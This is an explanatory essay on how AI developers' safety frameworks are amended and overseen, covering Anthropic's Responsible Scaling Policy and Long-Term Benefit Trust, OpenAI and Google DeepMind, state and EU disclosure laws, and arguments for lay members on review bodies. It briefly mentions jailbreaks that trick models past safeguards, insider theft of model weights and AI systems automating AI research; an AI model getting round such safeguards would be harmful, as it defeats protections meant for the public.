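# Lay and public-interest representation in oversight of AI developers' safety frameworks

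## Safety frameworks, and what lay and public-interest members are

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which severe dangers it tests its models for, what protections it applies, and how it decides whether to go ahead with a model. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Most of the dangers they cover are catastrophic, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or AI systems that take over AI research. Developers write these frameworks themselves, so they can also change them. Several proposals would have people from outside the industry, some with no technical training, review those changes.

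The core of most frameworks is a conditional rule: if a model can do X (the threshold), the developer must have Y (the safeguard) in place. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, X is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Y is a set of protections that Anthropic calls ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. It includes classifiers (separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), controls on who can be exempted from that screening, rewards for outsiders who find ways around it, and security measures for the company's systems.

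The rest of a framework mostly supports such pairs by setting out how to test for the ability, how often, who reads the results, and what happens if the safeguard is not ready. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It counted nine that give conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight that give conditions for halting its development. All twelve provide for revising their own rules.

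For each threshold and its safeguard, a company should also decide how much risk may remain once the safeguard is working. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, call this the risk tolerance and want companies to state it as a probability and a severity of harm. They scored the same twelve companies on it, and none reached 25%. Companies tended to write "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. In the March 2025 edition of its comparison, METR noted that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. This gap matters for who should review frameworks, because a chemist can check whether a model's instructions would produce a working weapon but cannot establish in a laboratory how large a remaining chance of mass poisoning is tolerable.

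### From a company's promise to a legal duty

METR proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one in September of that year. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own, and four more joined later. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to set thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable" unless they reduced it, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks and the framework, so a company could meet this commitment by reporting that the public takes no part.

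The Seoul commitments were voluntary, but legislators in some places have since made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. California's law has been in force since January 2026 and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's requirement follows in January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. These laws require a company to have a framework and, in varying degrees, to be open about changes to it, but the company still writes it. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out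 that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

### Three kinds of change

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. Its detailed record of changes shows that "changing the framework" can mean quite different things.

The mildest change is a clarification, which makes the existing meaning plainer. In February 2026 Anthropic described one of its thresholds as AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI systems' abilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive, which is a lower bar because doubling the work does not necessarily double the progress. In April, Anthropic (2026) reworded the text and explained in the log on its website that it had meant the faster improvement. The same update stated that the company may pause development even where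 the policy does not require it. Anthropic already had this freedom, which is much weaker than a duty to pause. In November 2026 it held back new models and delayed early training of the next one, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described as a proactive step, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

A technical update changes how a company measures a danger, but is not meant to change how much danger it will accept. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its comprehensive rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to better match the threat the company had in mind. Specialists can debate, largely on technical grounds, whether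 such updates are improvements.

Other changes alter how much risk the company accepts, or who decides. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Since a rewrite in February 2026, the company's promises to delay have depended partly on what its competitors do. A change in who decides can take much less text, and it can tighten a framework as well as loosen it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports, in which the company periodically describes the dangers of its models and its reasons for proceeding. The LTBT also appoints directors of the company, and the board consults it on changes to the policy. No test or safeguard changed, but the company could no longer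 choose its reviewers alone.

A company's label for a change does not reliably show which kind of change it is. In May 2025 Anthropic announced what it called a "minor revision", a footnote amendment that was short and technical in form but narrowed a safeguard. Before the amendment, the ASL-3 security standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a foreign state had compromised. Afterwards it excluded all sophisticated insiders, so the company could meet the standard without protecting its models against theft by a skilled employee.

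A July 2026 revision is harder to classify because it looks like a point of measurement but also affects when outside review becomes automatic. Anthropic decided that its threshold for AI systems that automate AI research would not be crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. A model that crosses this threshold counts as "highly capable" under Anthropic's policy. When a risk report covers such a model and the public version has significant omissions, the company must obtain a full outside review, though the LTBT can ask for one at any time.

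It is more useful to judge a framework change by its effect, and to call it material if it alters a threshold, a safeguard, a duty to stop or delay, or who decides. By that test, the 2025 footnote and the July 2026 redefinition are material, but the sentence about being free to pause is not. Some technical updates will be material too, so a reviewing body could not leave everything technical to the company. Outsiders also need to see what has changed. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and argue that without a log of changes and reasons, observers cannot easily tell weakening from legitimate adaptation. Even a log has limits. For example, in a single entry in its policy, Anthropic describes the April clarifications as "mostly clarificatory" but also acknowledges "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

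### Four kinds of member

Companies and politicians tend to speak in general terms about who, other than the company, should look at material changes. In a statement that Fortune (2026) printed in June, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for frameworks "informed by technical expertise and broad stakeholder input". That phrase could cover at least four kinds of people, and a committee would work quite differently depending on which of them sat on it.

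An independent expert has professional knowledge of the subject and no stake in the company. Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers define this fairly strictly. Reviewers must have significant experience of testing models for dangerous abilities and should know how such tests can mislead. They should also have reasons to be candid, so a team that depends entirely on AI companies for its income would be a poor choice. Neither the organisation nor the individuals who carry out the review can have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals must also have no family or other close personal relationship with anyone there.

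A lay member has no professional expertise in AI and no ties to the industry. The term is relative to the field, so a surgeon would be an expert on a hospital committee but a lay member of a committee about AI. Some proposals would choose lay members by sortition, a lottery that the organisers usually adjust so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. Only the group as a whole has this resemblance, so a single member chosen this way does not represent the public, or even other people in the same occupation.

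A public-interest member is someone whose task is to look after the interests of the public at large. They may have any background, such as being a professor of computer science or a former head of a charity. A stakeholder representative speaks for a named group, such as workers, users or consumers, and is expected to favour that group. A trade union's delegate, for example, may press for the protection of jobs as part of the role, even where this makes a product more expensive for everyone else.

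These definitions depend on what a person knows, what ties the person has, and on whose behalf the person acts, so one person can fit two of them, or fit one that an observer would not expect. For example, a former judge might sit on a trust that a company set up to oversee the company. The judge may serve the public interest conscientiously, and long practice in weighing evidence and hearing both sides is a qualification for the work. But a seat on the company's own trust is a tie to the industry, so the judge is not a lay member. The judge is also not a representative of the public in any ordinary sense, because the judge was not chosen by election or lottery and a career on the bench is far from typical. Unless the judge knows a good deal about AI, the judge is not an independent expert either.

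Having such a trustee would support a company's claim that someone in its structure is looking after the public interest, but not a claim that ordinary people have had a say. A mixed body, a committee on which lay or public-interest members sit with technical experts, could also have no lay members. For example, a committee of six professors would qualify as mixed if two of them held public-interest seats.

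### Compliance, adequacy and acceptability

People who call for "independent review" of safety frameworks may have any of three questions in mind, and what members can usefully contribute depends on which one they are asked.

One question in oversight is whether the company followed its own rules. Anthropic commissions an outside review of this roughly once a year, but the review's terms limit it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Illinois will require yearly compliance audits from 2028. Checking compliance is a job for auditors, and their findings are only as informative as the rules are exact. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even about steps as serious as pausing development. It is hard to see how an auditor could catch a company breaking such a rule.

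The rules can also be judged on technical adequacy, meaning whether they would keep risk down if the company followed them to the letter. Stelling and colleagues tried to assess this by scoring the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores are based on what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. In New York, a new research centre at Binghamton University is to help the state's AI office review the frameworks that companies submit, which will give the state a standing source of such judgments.

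The remaining question, whether a change is acceptable to the public, can stay open even when the other two have good answers. The footnote of May 2025 is an example. A compliance reviewer would ask whether the right people approved the amendment and whether the company published it. A technical reviewer would examine Anthropic's reasons, which were that misuse was more likely to come from a jailbreak (a way of tricking a model past its safeguards) than from a stolen model, and that the few employees able to steal one did not significantly affect the risk. Even if both reviewers were satisfied, some risk of theft by an insider would remain. The company would save the cost of guarding against it, while any harm would fall largely on people who had no part in the decision. Expertise in computer security does not settle whether they should have to bear that risk, and in return for what, because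 those are questions about fairness and about who is entitled to decide.

The need to judge whether a risk is acceptable gives lay and public-interest members their strongest claim to a seat. That claim has limits, because deciding whether a risk is worth running requires some idea of how large it is, and lay members would depend on experts for that. Experts also already answer questions of value. Anthropic, for example, asks its outside reviewers to consider whether the passages it withholds from a public risk report strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency. Knowing how to test a model for dangerous abilities does not specially qualify someone to judge that balance.

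The most prominent recent agreement on oversight in the United States does not change who makes this judgment. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with four layers of control: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). All four concern whether the controls work and whether the company fixes problems. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and said that he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee the agreement (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

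## Who can change a safety framework today

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can each change their safety frameworks without the agreement of anyone outside their corporate structures. Executives or internal committees draft the changes, and a board or chief executive approves them. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a body within their structure meant to look after the public interest, but an ordinary amendment does not need its approval. Laws in California and the European Union require companies to disclose changes, but only after making them.

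### How Anthropic amends its policy

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approves decisions to develop or release models, and interprets the policy where its meaning is unclear. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, with a list of changes from the previous one. It does not have to publish a draft, so outsiders may not learn of a change until it takes effect.

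Consultation is weaker than approval because the board has to hear the trustees but can go ahead if they object. Anthropic also has no duty to publish their advice, so readers of a new version cannot tell whether the trustees welcomed it, opposed it or asked for something different.

The LTBT does have a veto on two matters. Since April 2026, the trustees have had to approve the choice of outside reviewers for risk reports. They must also approve certain risk reports. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report and then send it to the board and the LTBT. But both the board and the LTBT must approve the report if a major role in the decision to go ahead is played by what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own models add little danger because competitors' models already pose much the same danger. If Anthropic also judges that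 the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, it must describe how its models and protections compare with competitors' and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that a risk report gives the company a way to signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high even as it proceeds.

| Decision at Anthropic | Who decides | Role of the LTBT |
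|---|---|---|
| Amending the policy | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Gives advice |
| Approving an ordinary risk report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Receives it afterwards |
| Approving a risk report that relies heavily on marginal risk | The board and the LTBT | Must approve |
| Choosing outside reviewers | The company, after consulting the board | Must approve |
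| Requesting an outside review of a risk report | The LTBT | Decides by itself |
| Changing the safety roadmap | The company | Receives it |

The veto over marginal-risk reports depends on what counts as "a major role". The policy does not name a separate person to decide this, and the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so the officer may decide whether to lose their own power to approve a report. A larger weakness is that both vetoes exist only in the policy, so the board could remove them by an ordinary amendment after consulting the trustees who hold them.

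Anthropic can also alter some safeguards without amending the policy. It has promised to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as its present ASL-3 measures, but it may change the specific measures and will report the changes in its risk reports. Its plans for stronger security and monitoring are in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic describes as a set of public goals, not hard commitments. In April 2026, Anthropic reasonably replaced the goal of launching ambitious security research projects, which it had met, with more detailed goals for those projects. It could lower a goal in the same way, although it has promised to try not to do so merely because it has failed to reach the goal.

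Anthropic's board also used to have more oversight of the tests. In October 2024 the company stopped specifying its evaluations in advance, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to pre-approve them. This is a sensible reason to leave the choice of tests to specialists. But after several such changes, much of what determines the actual level of protection is outside the document the board must approve, and a body entitled to review only amendments to that document would not see it.

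### Who controls the board

The LTBT can only advise on amendments, so its influence over them comes mainly from its power to elect directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, which lets them elect a number of directors that was to grow over time. These directors will make up a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before the company sold shares to the public. The shares carry no right to profits and no vote on general shareholder matters.

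In principle, trustees who thought a proposed amendment was dangerous could warn the directors they had appointed and replace those who voted for it. How far they could go in practice depends on one of the board's seven seats. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the LTBT can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, while the founders control the choice of the other three. But HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the LTBT nominates the fourth director and cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also calls one of the LTBT's seats "trickier" than the rest. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the nominating committee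 includes Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because the LTBT elects most of its board.

If that account is right, the trustees control three of the seven board seats on their own, so they could not replace a majority of the board in a dispute with the founders unless the committee agreed.

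A vacancy further weakened the LTBT's position during 2026. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) examined the company's certificate of incorporation and found that one of the LTBT's four board seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The trustees had still not filled it on October 7. The vacancy left their appointees as three of the six sitting directors, and the certificate let the chief executive break a tie. The LTBT's appointees therefore did not form a majority when the board approved version 3.4 of the policy in July. This was because the trustees had not used their power to fill the seat, rather than because of any manoeuvre by the founders.

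#### The trustees

The LTBT is designed to have five trustees. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in loops. The founders helped select the first trustees. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence, and he called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

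The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, which looks for expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. In January 2026 the LTBT added Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and Anthropic emphasised his background in law and international affairs. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July, and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

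These are distinguished public-interest members, but none of them is there as a lay member. People with such careers are used to questioning specialists and weighing large risks, which is useful in a body that has to advise on thresholds for biological weapons. But the public has no part in choosing them, and a group that picks its own successors can easily go on picking people like itself. Mowshowitz has a different complaint, that the LTBT still looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. Addressing the first problem would mean appointing more ordinary citizens, while addressing the second would mean appointing more alignment researchers, and it would be hard to do both with five seats.

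#### What the share listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Just before the listing, the company issued a single Class F share to an entity owned by its seven co-founders. This share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the LTBT does not choose. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and the ordinary voting shares together carry the remaining 49.9%. Public investors therefore cannot use their votes to force the safety framework to be loosened for profit or tightened.

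The listing also changed who can terminate the LTBT. In June 2026 Fortune reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could do so. Now all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders must agree, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). This protects the trustees better against outside investors, since a single founder can block them, but less well against the founders. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a powerful model for more tests, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their control. Mowshowitz reads the filing the same way. Employees have a special class of voting shares for certain matters, and their votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

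The process for changing the framework is rather circular. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, is one of the two people who propose amendments. He also votes on them as a director, and as a founder he shares control of the vote that fills three of the seven board seats, including his own. The LTBT is the main check on him, but it can survive a dispute with investors more easily than one with him and his co-founders. This may not matter while founders and trustees want the same things. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

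The founders' control is meant to end once most of them have left. The Standard reports that their special share will then disappear and the board will divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms. After that, the LTBT would be the most powerful single party in the company.

Critics have long complained that they could not check any of this against the LTBT's own rules. As of early October 2026, neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement, which might bind the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways, was public. loops argued that Anthropic should publish both, and thought the listing might lead to their release. The registration statement did make the main powers of the LTBT and the founders much clearer, but a summary of powers is less useful than the agreement itself for finding out on what grounds a trustee could lose a seat or whether the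 trustees have a right to see particular documents.

### The February 2026 rewrite

The largest change to a safety framework to date took effect on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework removed the company's promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. The promise had applied since 2023, regardless of what other companies did.

The old rules had been getting harder to apply. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than the company would have liked.

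Anthropic has replaced the single promise with two lists: what it plans to do regardless of what others do, and stricter measures that it thinks the whole industry should take but does not commit to taking alone. For example, it thinks developers of AI systems that could automate the work of large research teams should make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use the models to cause catastrophic harm. On its own, Anthropic plans security research projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, tests of the models' behaviour and risk reports with outside review, but it does not guarantee how safe such systems would be.

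Anthropic's policy still requires it to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it can match them. Many people worry about a situation between these two, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The policy no longer requires Anthropic to stop in that situation, although the company has said it would strongly consider doing so.

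Anthropic gives a collective action problem as its main reason. The danger to society depends on all developers together. If one pauses to install safeguards while the rest continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic argues that a promise that looks responsible for a single firm could therefore leave the world less safe. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but judged it likely enough to prepare for. It also concluded that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

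Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting at Anthropic, defended the new version in a personal post on the forum LessWrong. He argued that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might relax its requirements if competitors did not adopt similar ones. But he accepted that many people had understood the policy as a binding promise to pause even if competitors did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. He also thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

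Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI regulation, listed the rewrite among his reasons for doubting Anthropic. He says the company abandoned its commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Dario Amodei replied in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he defended the change as necessary for flexibility and pointed to costly steps the company had taken for safety, such as aggressive filtering of biological information.

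Neither side is plainly wrong. Whether competitors would speed ahead if Anthropic paused is a factual question, and people who know the industry can offer evidence on it. Even if they would, it does not follow that a company may expose people to a danger because someone else would expose them to a similar one anyway, and specialists in testing models have no special authority to judge that argument. Many people reject it when a factory uses it to justify polluting a river that other factories already pollute, while others would say that a clean factory helps nobody if it closes down.

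Few people considered the rewrite before it was adopted, and the public had no opportunity to comment. Under the amendment procedure, the board had to approve it after consulting the LTBT. Anthropic also showed an early draft to at least one independent expert, Chris Painter, the policy director of METR, according to TIME's report on the change in February 2026. Painter thought the company was responding to a real problem, because methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models. But he worried that without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm.

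The change to version 3.0 was also hard to follow afterwards. Anthropic posted marked-up copies showing every altered word for several small revisions, including the footnote of May 2025, but it lists none for version 3.0. The entry in the policy's log is two sentences long, and the second directs readers to a separate explanation. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might have been hard to read, but a table setting each old commitment beside its replacement would have let outsiders see at once what had been removed.

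Anthropic ranked first of the twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues, but the scores date from December 2025, before the rewrite. Anthropic's score is for a text that contained the promise it has since dropped, not for its present policy.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI changes its Preparedness Framework through the same process it uses for decisions about models. Under the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides. The board can review and reverse these decisions. On paper, this gives OpenAI's chief executive more power over the text than Anthropic's has, because Anthropic's board must approve every amendment.

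OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business and owns 26% of it. As part of the restructuring, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general. Stokel-Walker explains that the memorandum confirmed the foundation's right to appoint and remove every director of the business. It also gave the foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to require changes to safety procedures. The committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds.

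OpenAI's committee can directly order the company to do something differently, while the LTBT's trustees would have to work through the directors they appoint. If OpenAI loosened its framework, the committee could presumably require it to restore the safeguard. But the committee would have to notice the change and decide to act, which is harder than withholding approval, because under OpenAI's procedure a change goes through if the committee does nothing.

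Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which creates a conflict of interest. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two arrangements reduce this conflict. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends meetings of the company's board as an observer without a vote. Like the LTBT's trustees, though, Kolter and Christiano are not lay people, and their expertise is in AI itself.

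The memorandum may not be permanent. One critic told Fortune that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if the company's structure made it difficult to sell shares at a reasonable price. OpenAI would at least be asking public officials, whereas Anthropic's founders and shareholders could dissolve the LTBT without consulting any public official.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary listed company, and has no trust or foundation above it. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council, were to approve its responses to dangerous capabilities. The AGI Safety Council was also to review periodically how the company carried out the framework. No outside body had a vote on amendments. Shareholders could complain about a change and governments could react to it, but nobody within the company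 has the specific task of asking whether the public would accept it.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

So far, legislators have mainly required developers to disclose framework changes. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It can leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what it left out and why. The law does not define "material", so a developer has to decide whether a change is large enough to require a justification. A company might decide that a change like the 2025 footnote was too minor to require one.

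New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows the Californian law, including the duty to publish and justify material changes within 30 days. It adds a state office that receives the frameworks and can examine them with expert help. This makes informed criticism more likely, but a company does not need the office's permission to change its framework.

The European Union's code of practice requires faster disclosure to officials but less disclosure to the public. Within five business days of confirming an update to its framework, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to the new version and a log of what changed and why. It has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Signatories must also explain whether outsiders, including governments, influence decisions to go ahead with a model, though as with the Seoul commitments,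 a company can answer that they have no influence.

None of these rules gives the public a say before a change takes effect. They require neither a draft for public comment nor a waiting period in which a regulator could object. A company can amend its framework, release a model under the amendment the next day, and wait almost a month before justifying the change to Californians. Having to defend a change in public may still make a company think harder about making it. But by the time the justification appears, critics are asking the company to reverse a decision that employees and customers may already depend on.

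### Two documents, one of them for the law

Such duties apply only to the document a company designates as its legal framework, which may not be the one the public knows. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses legal requirements that differ from it, including those of SB 53, in separate compliance frameworks. It says it wants to keep the policy focused on its most central measures, and that it uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense that does not match any statute's definition. OpenAI also has a second document alongside its Preparedness Framework, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026.

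Different laws use different definitions, and a single text that satisfied all of them might be long and hard to follow. But Calvin described Anthropic as the first company to create a weaker compliance framework alongside its main policy, and objected that it contained no binding provisions on internal deployment, the use of models within the company before or without public release. In the exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei defended this, like the rewrite, on grounds of flexibility. If Calvin's description is accurate, California could fine Anthropic for breaking the weaker document, while the promises people usually quote from its main policy would be enforceable mainly through the company's reputation.

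The same split makes it easier to avoid the duty to justify changes. Anthropic's promise to stop, which it withdrew in February 2026, was in its voluntary policy, so SB 53's 30-day rule may not have applied to the most important framework change any developer has made. Anthropic published its reasons anyway, but a company that preferred to say less could keep its ambitious commitments in a voluntary text and later delete them without changing the text the law covers. A reviewing body would therefore need authority over every document in which a company makes safety commitments, including the roadmaps and risk reports to which it has moved some of the details.

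## What lay members add to technical committees

A body with authority over all of a company's safety documents could include only specialists, who would read the documents faster than anyone else and misunderstand less. Anyone who wants to add lay members has to explain what the specialists would miss.

### The case for lay members

Measuring a risk does not settle whether it is acceptable. Suppose a new model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, but also speeds up medical research enough to save 150 lives a year. The expected toll of the attack is 100 deaths a year, so on average the model saves more people than it kills. Someone could still reasonably refuse the trade, because the deaths would come all at once and might fall on people who gained nothing from the research. A specialist may be able to improve the 1 in 10,000 estimate, but that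 skill does not help decide how much those two reasons should count.

Company leaders already trade risks against benefits on other people's behalf. In an autumn 2026 interview, Sam Altman explained OpenAI's approach by saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and for people having agency. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Anthropic made a similar judgement in February 2026, when it decided that its competitors' conduct could release it from its promise to stop.

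People who bear a risk also have a claim to take part in deciding whether to run it. In medicine this usually means consent, since a patient can read about an experimental drug and refuse it. Nobody can refuse exposure to an epidemic that somebody else starts with a model's help, so the nearest substitute for consent is a share in the decision. But this argument does not by itself justify seats for lay people on a committee, because four lay members would give a say to only four of the millions of people who face the danger. An election, a public consultation, or a lottery in which everyone had the same chance of a seat might serve the others better.

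Lay members may also notice things that experts overlook. People who have worked together on a problem for years come to share assumptions and stop defending them to one another. A newcomer to Anthropic's security standard might ask why the company can meet it when a skilled employee could still steal the model, and the company would need an answer that made sense to someone who did not already accept it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seats patients on its advisory committees, and its employees have said that patients bring "a street sense" and ask questions that nobody else would raise, according to Lenhart (2026), in *The Federal Government Should Pilot a Decision Subject Representative Program*. Lay members do not have to represent anyone to ask such questions, so a retired judge might do it as well as a bus driver, as long as neither had adopted the field's assumptions.

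### Objections and replies

Lay members may get things wrong. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, presents the cases for both expert leadership and public participation. The case for expert leadership draws partly on the French physicist and philosopher Étienne Klein, who argues that science establishes truth by evidence and method, whereas democracy gives every voice the same weight. Ter-Minassian adds that exaggerated threats and unrealistic optimism both distort the public's picture of AI. A committee that shared these distortions could demand a useless safeguard or approve a bad one.

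The best reply is to divide the work, so that specialists estimate how large a risk is and lay members join them in judging whether it is worth running. This fits one of Ter-Minassian's own examples, the Covid lockdowns, which she cites as a case in which expertise rightly overrode public opinion. Epidemiologists could estimate how many infections a lockdown would prevent, but whether that justified closing schools was a decision for politicians. The division is harder to maintain when the estimate is very uncertain. If specialists can say only that a risk lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, choosing which figure to plan for is partly a judgement about how cautious to be.

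Ter-Minassian also reports the worry that democratic procedures are too slow for AI. Anthropic issued a new version of its policy about every two months in 2026, and a board that needed four months to review each one would never catch up. Delay can also hold back improvements when a company wants to tighten a safeguard quickly. One reply is that framework changes are rarely emergencies and the company chooses when to propose them. A standing committee would not have to relearn the subject each time, and it could let a company tighten its rules immediately and make it wait only before loosening them.

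Another complaint is tokenism. Lenhart uses the term "participation washing" for consulting people for show, without giving them influence over the result. The French Citizens' Convention on Climate, which began in 2019, led to a well-known disappointment of this kind. Its 150 members, chosen by lottery, met for seven sessions over several months and produced 149 proposals. The president had promised to submit these "without a filter" to a referendum, to parliament or to direct implementation. According to Ter-Minassian, the government's 2021 law weakened several of the main proposals, and most did not take effect in their original form.

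The risk of tokenism is a reason to give lay members stronger terms, such as a vote and a right to written answers to their objections, more than a reason to exclude them. The risk is greater when a company sets up the committee, because the company can gain a reputation for openness even if it never changes a decision.

Lay members may also defer to the experts in the room even when they have a vote. Some members of the French convention felt that experts were steering them, particularly when the experts' advice conflicted with what the citizens wanted. Defenders of lay membership usually reply that deference depends on numbers and roles. They argue that one lay person among fourteen scientists will keep quiet, but eight among ten might not. Research ethics boards offer some evidence on this.

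Another objection, mainly one of principle, is that elected governments should decide whether to restrict AI, because voters can remove a legislator but not a lay member of a committee. If an elected government has decided not to restrict AI, that is itself a public decision, and an unelected committee that blocked a company would be replacing that decision with its own values. The same objection applies to Meta's Oversight Board, which the company created to rule on what users may post.

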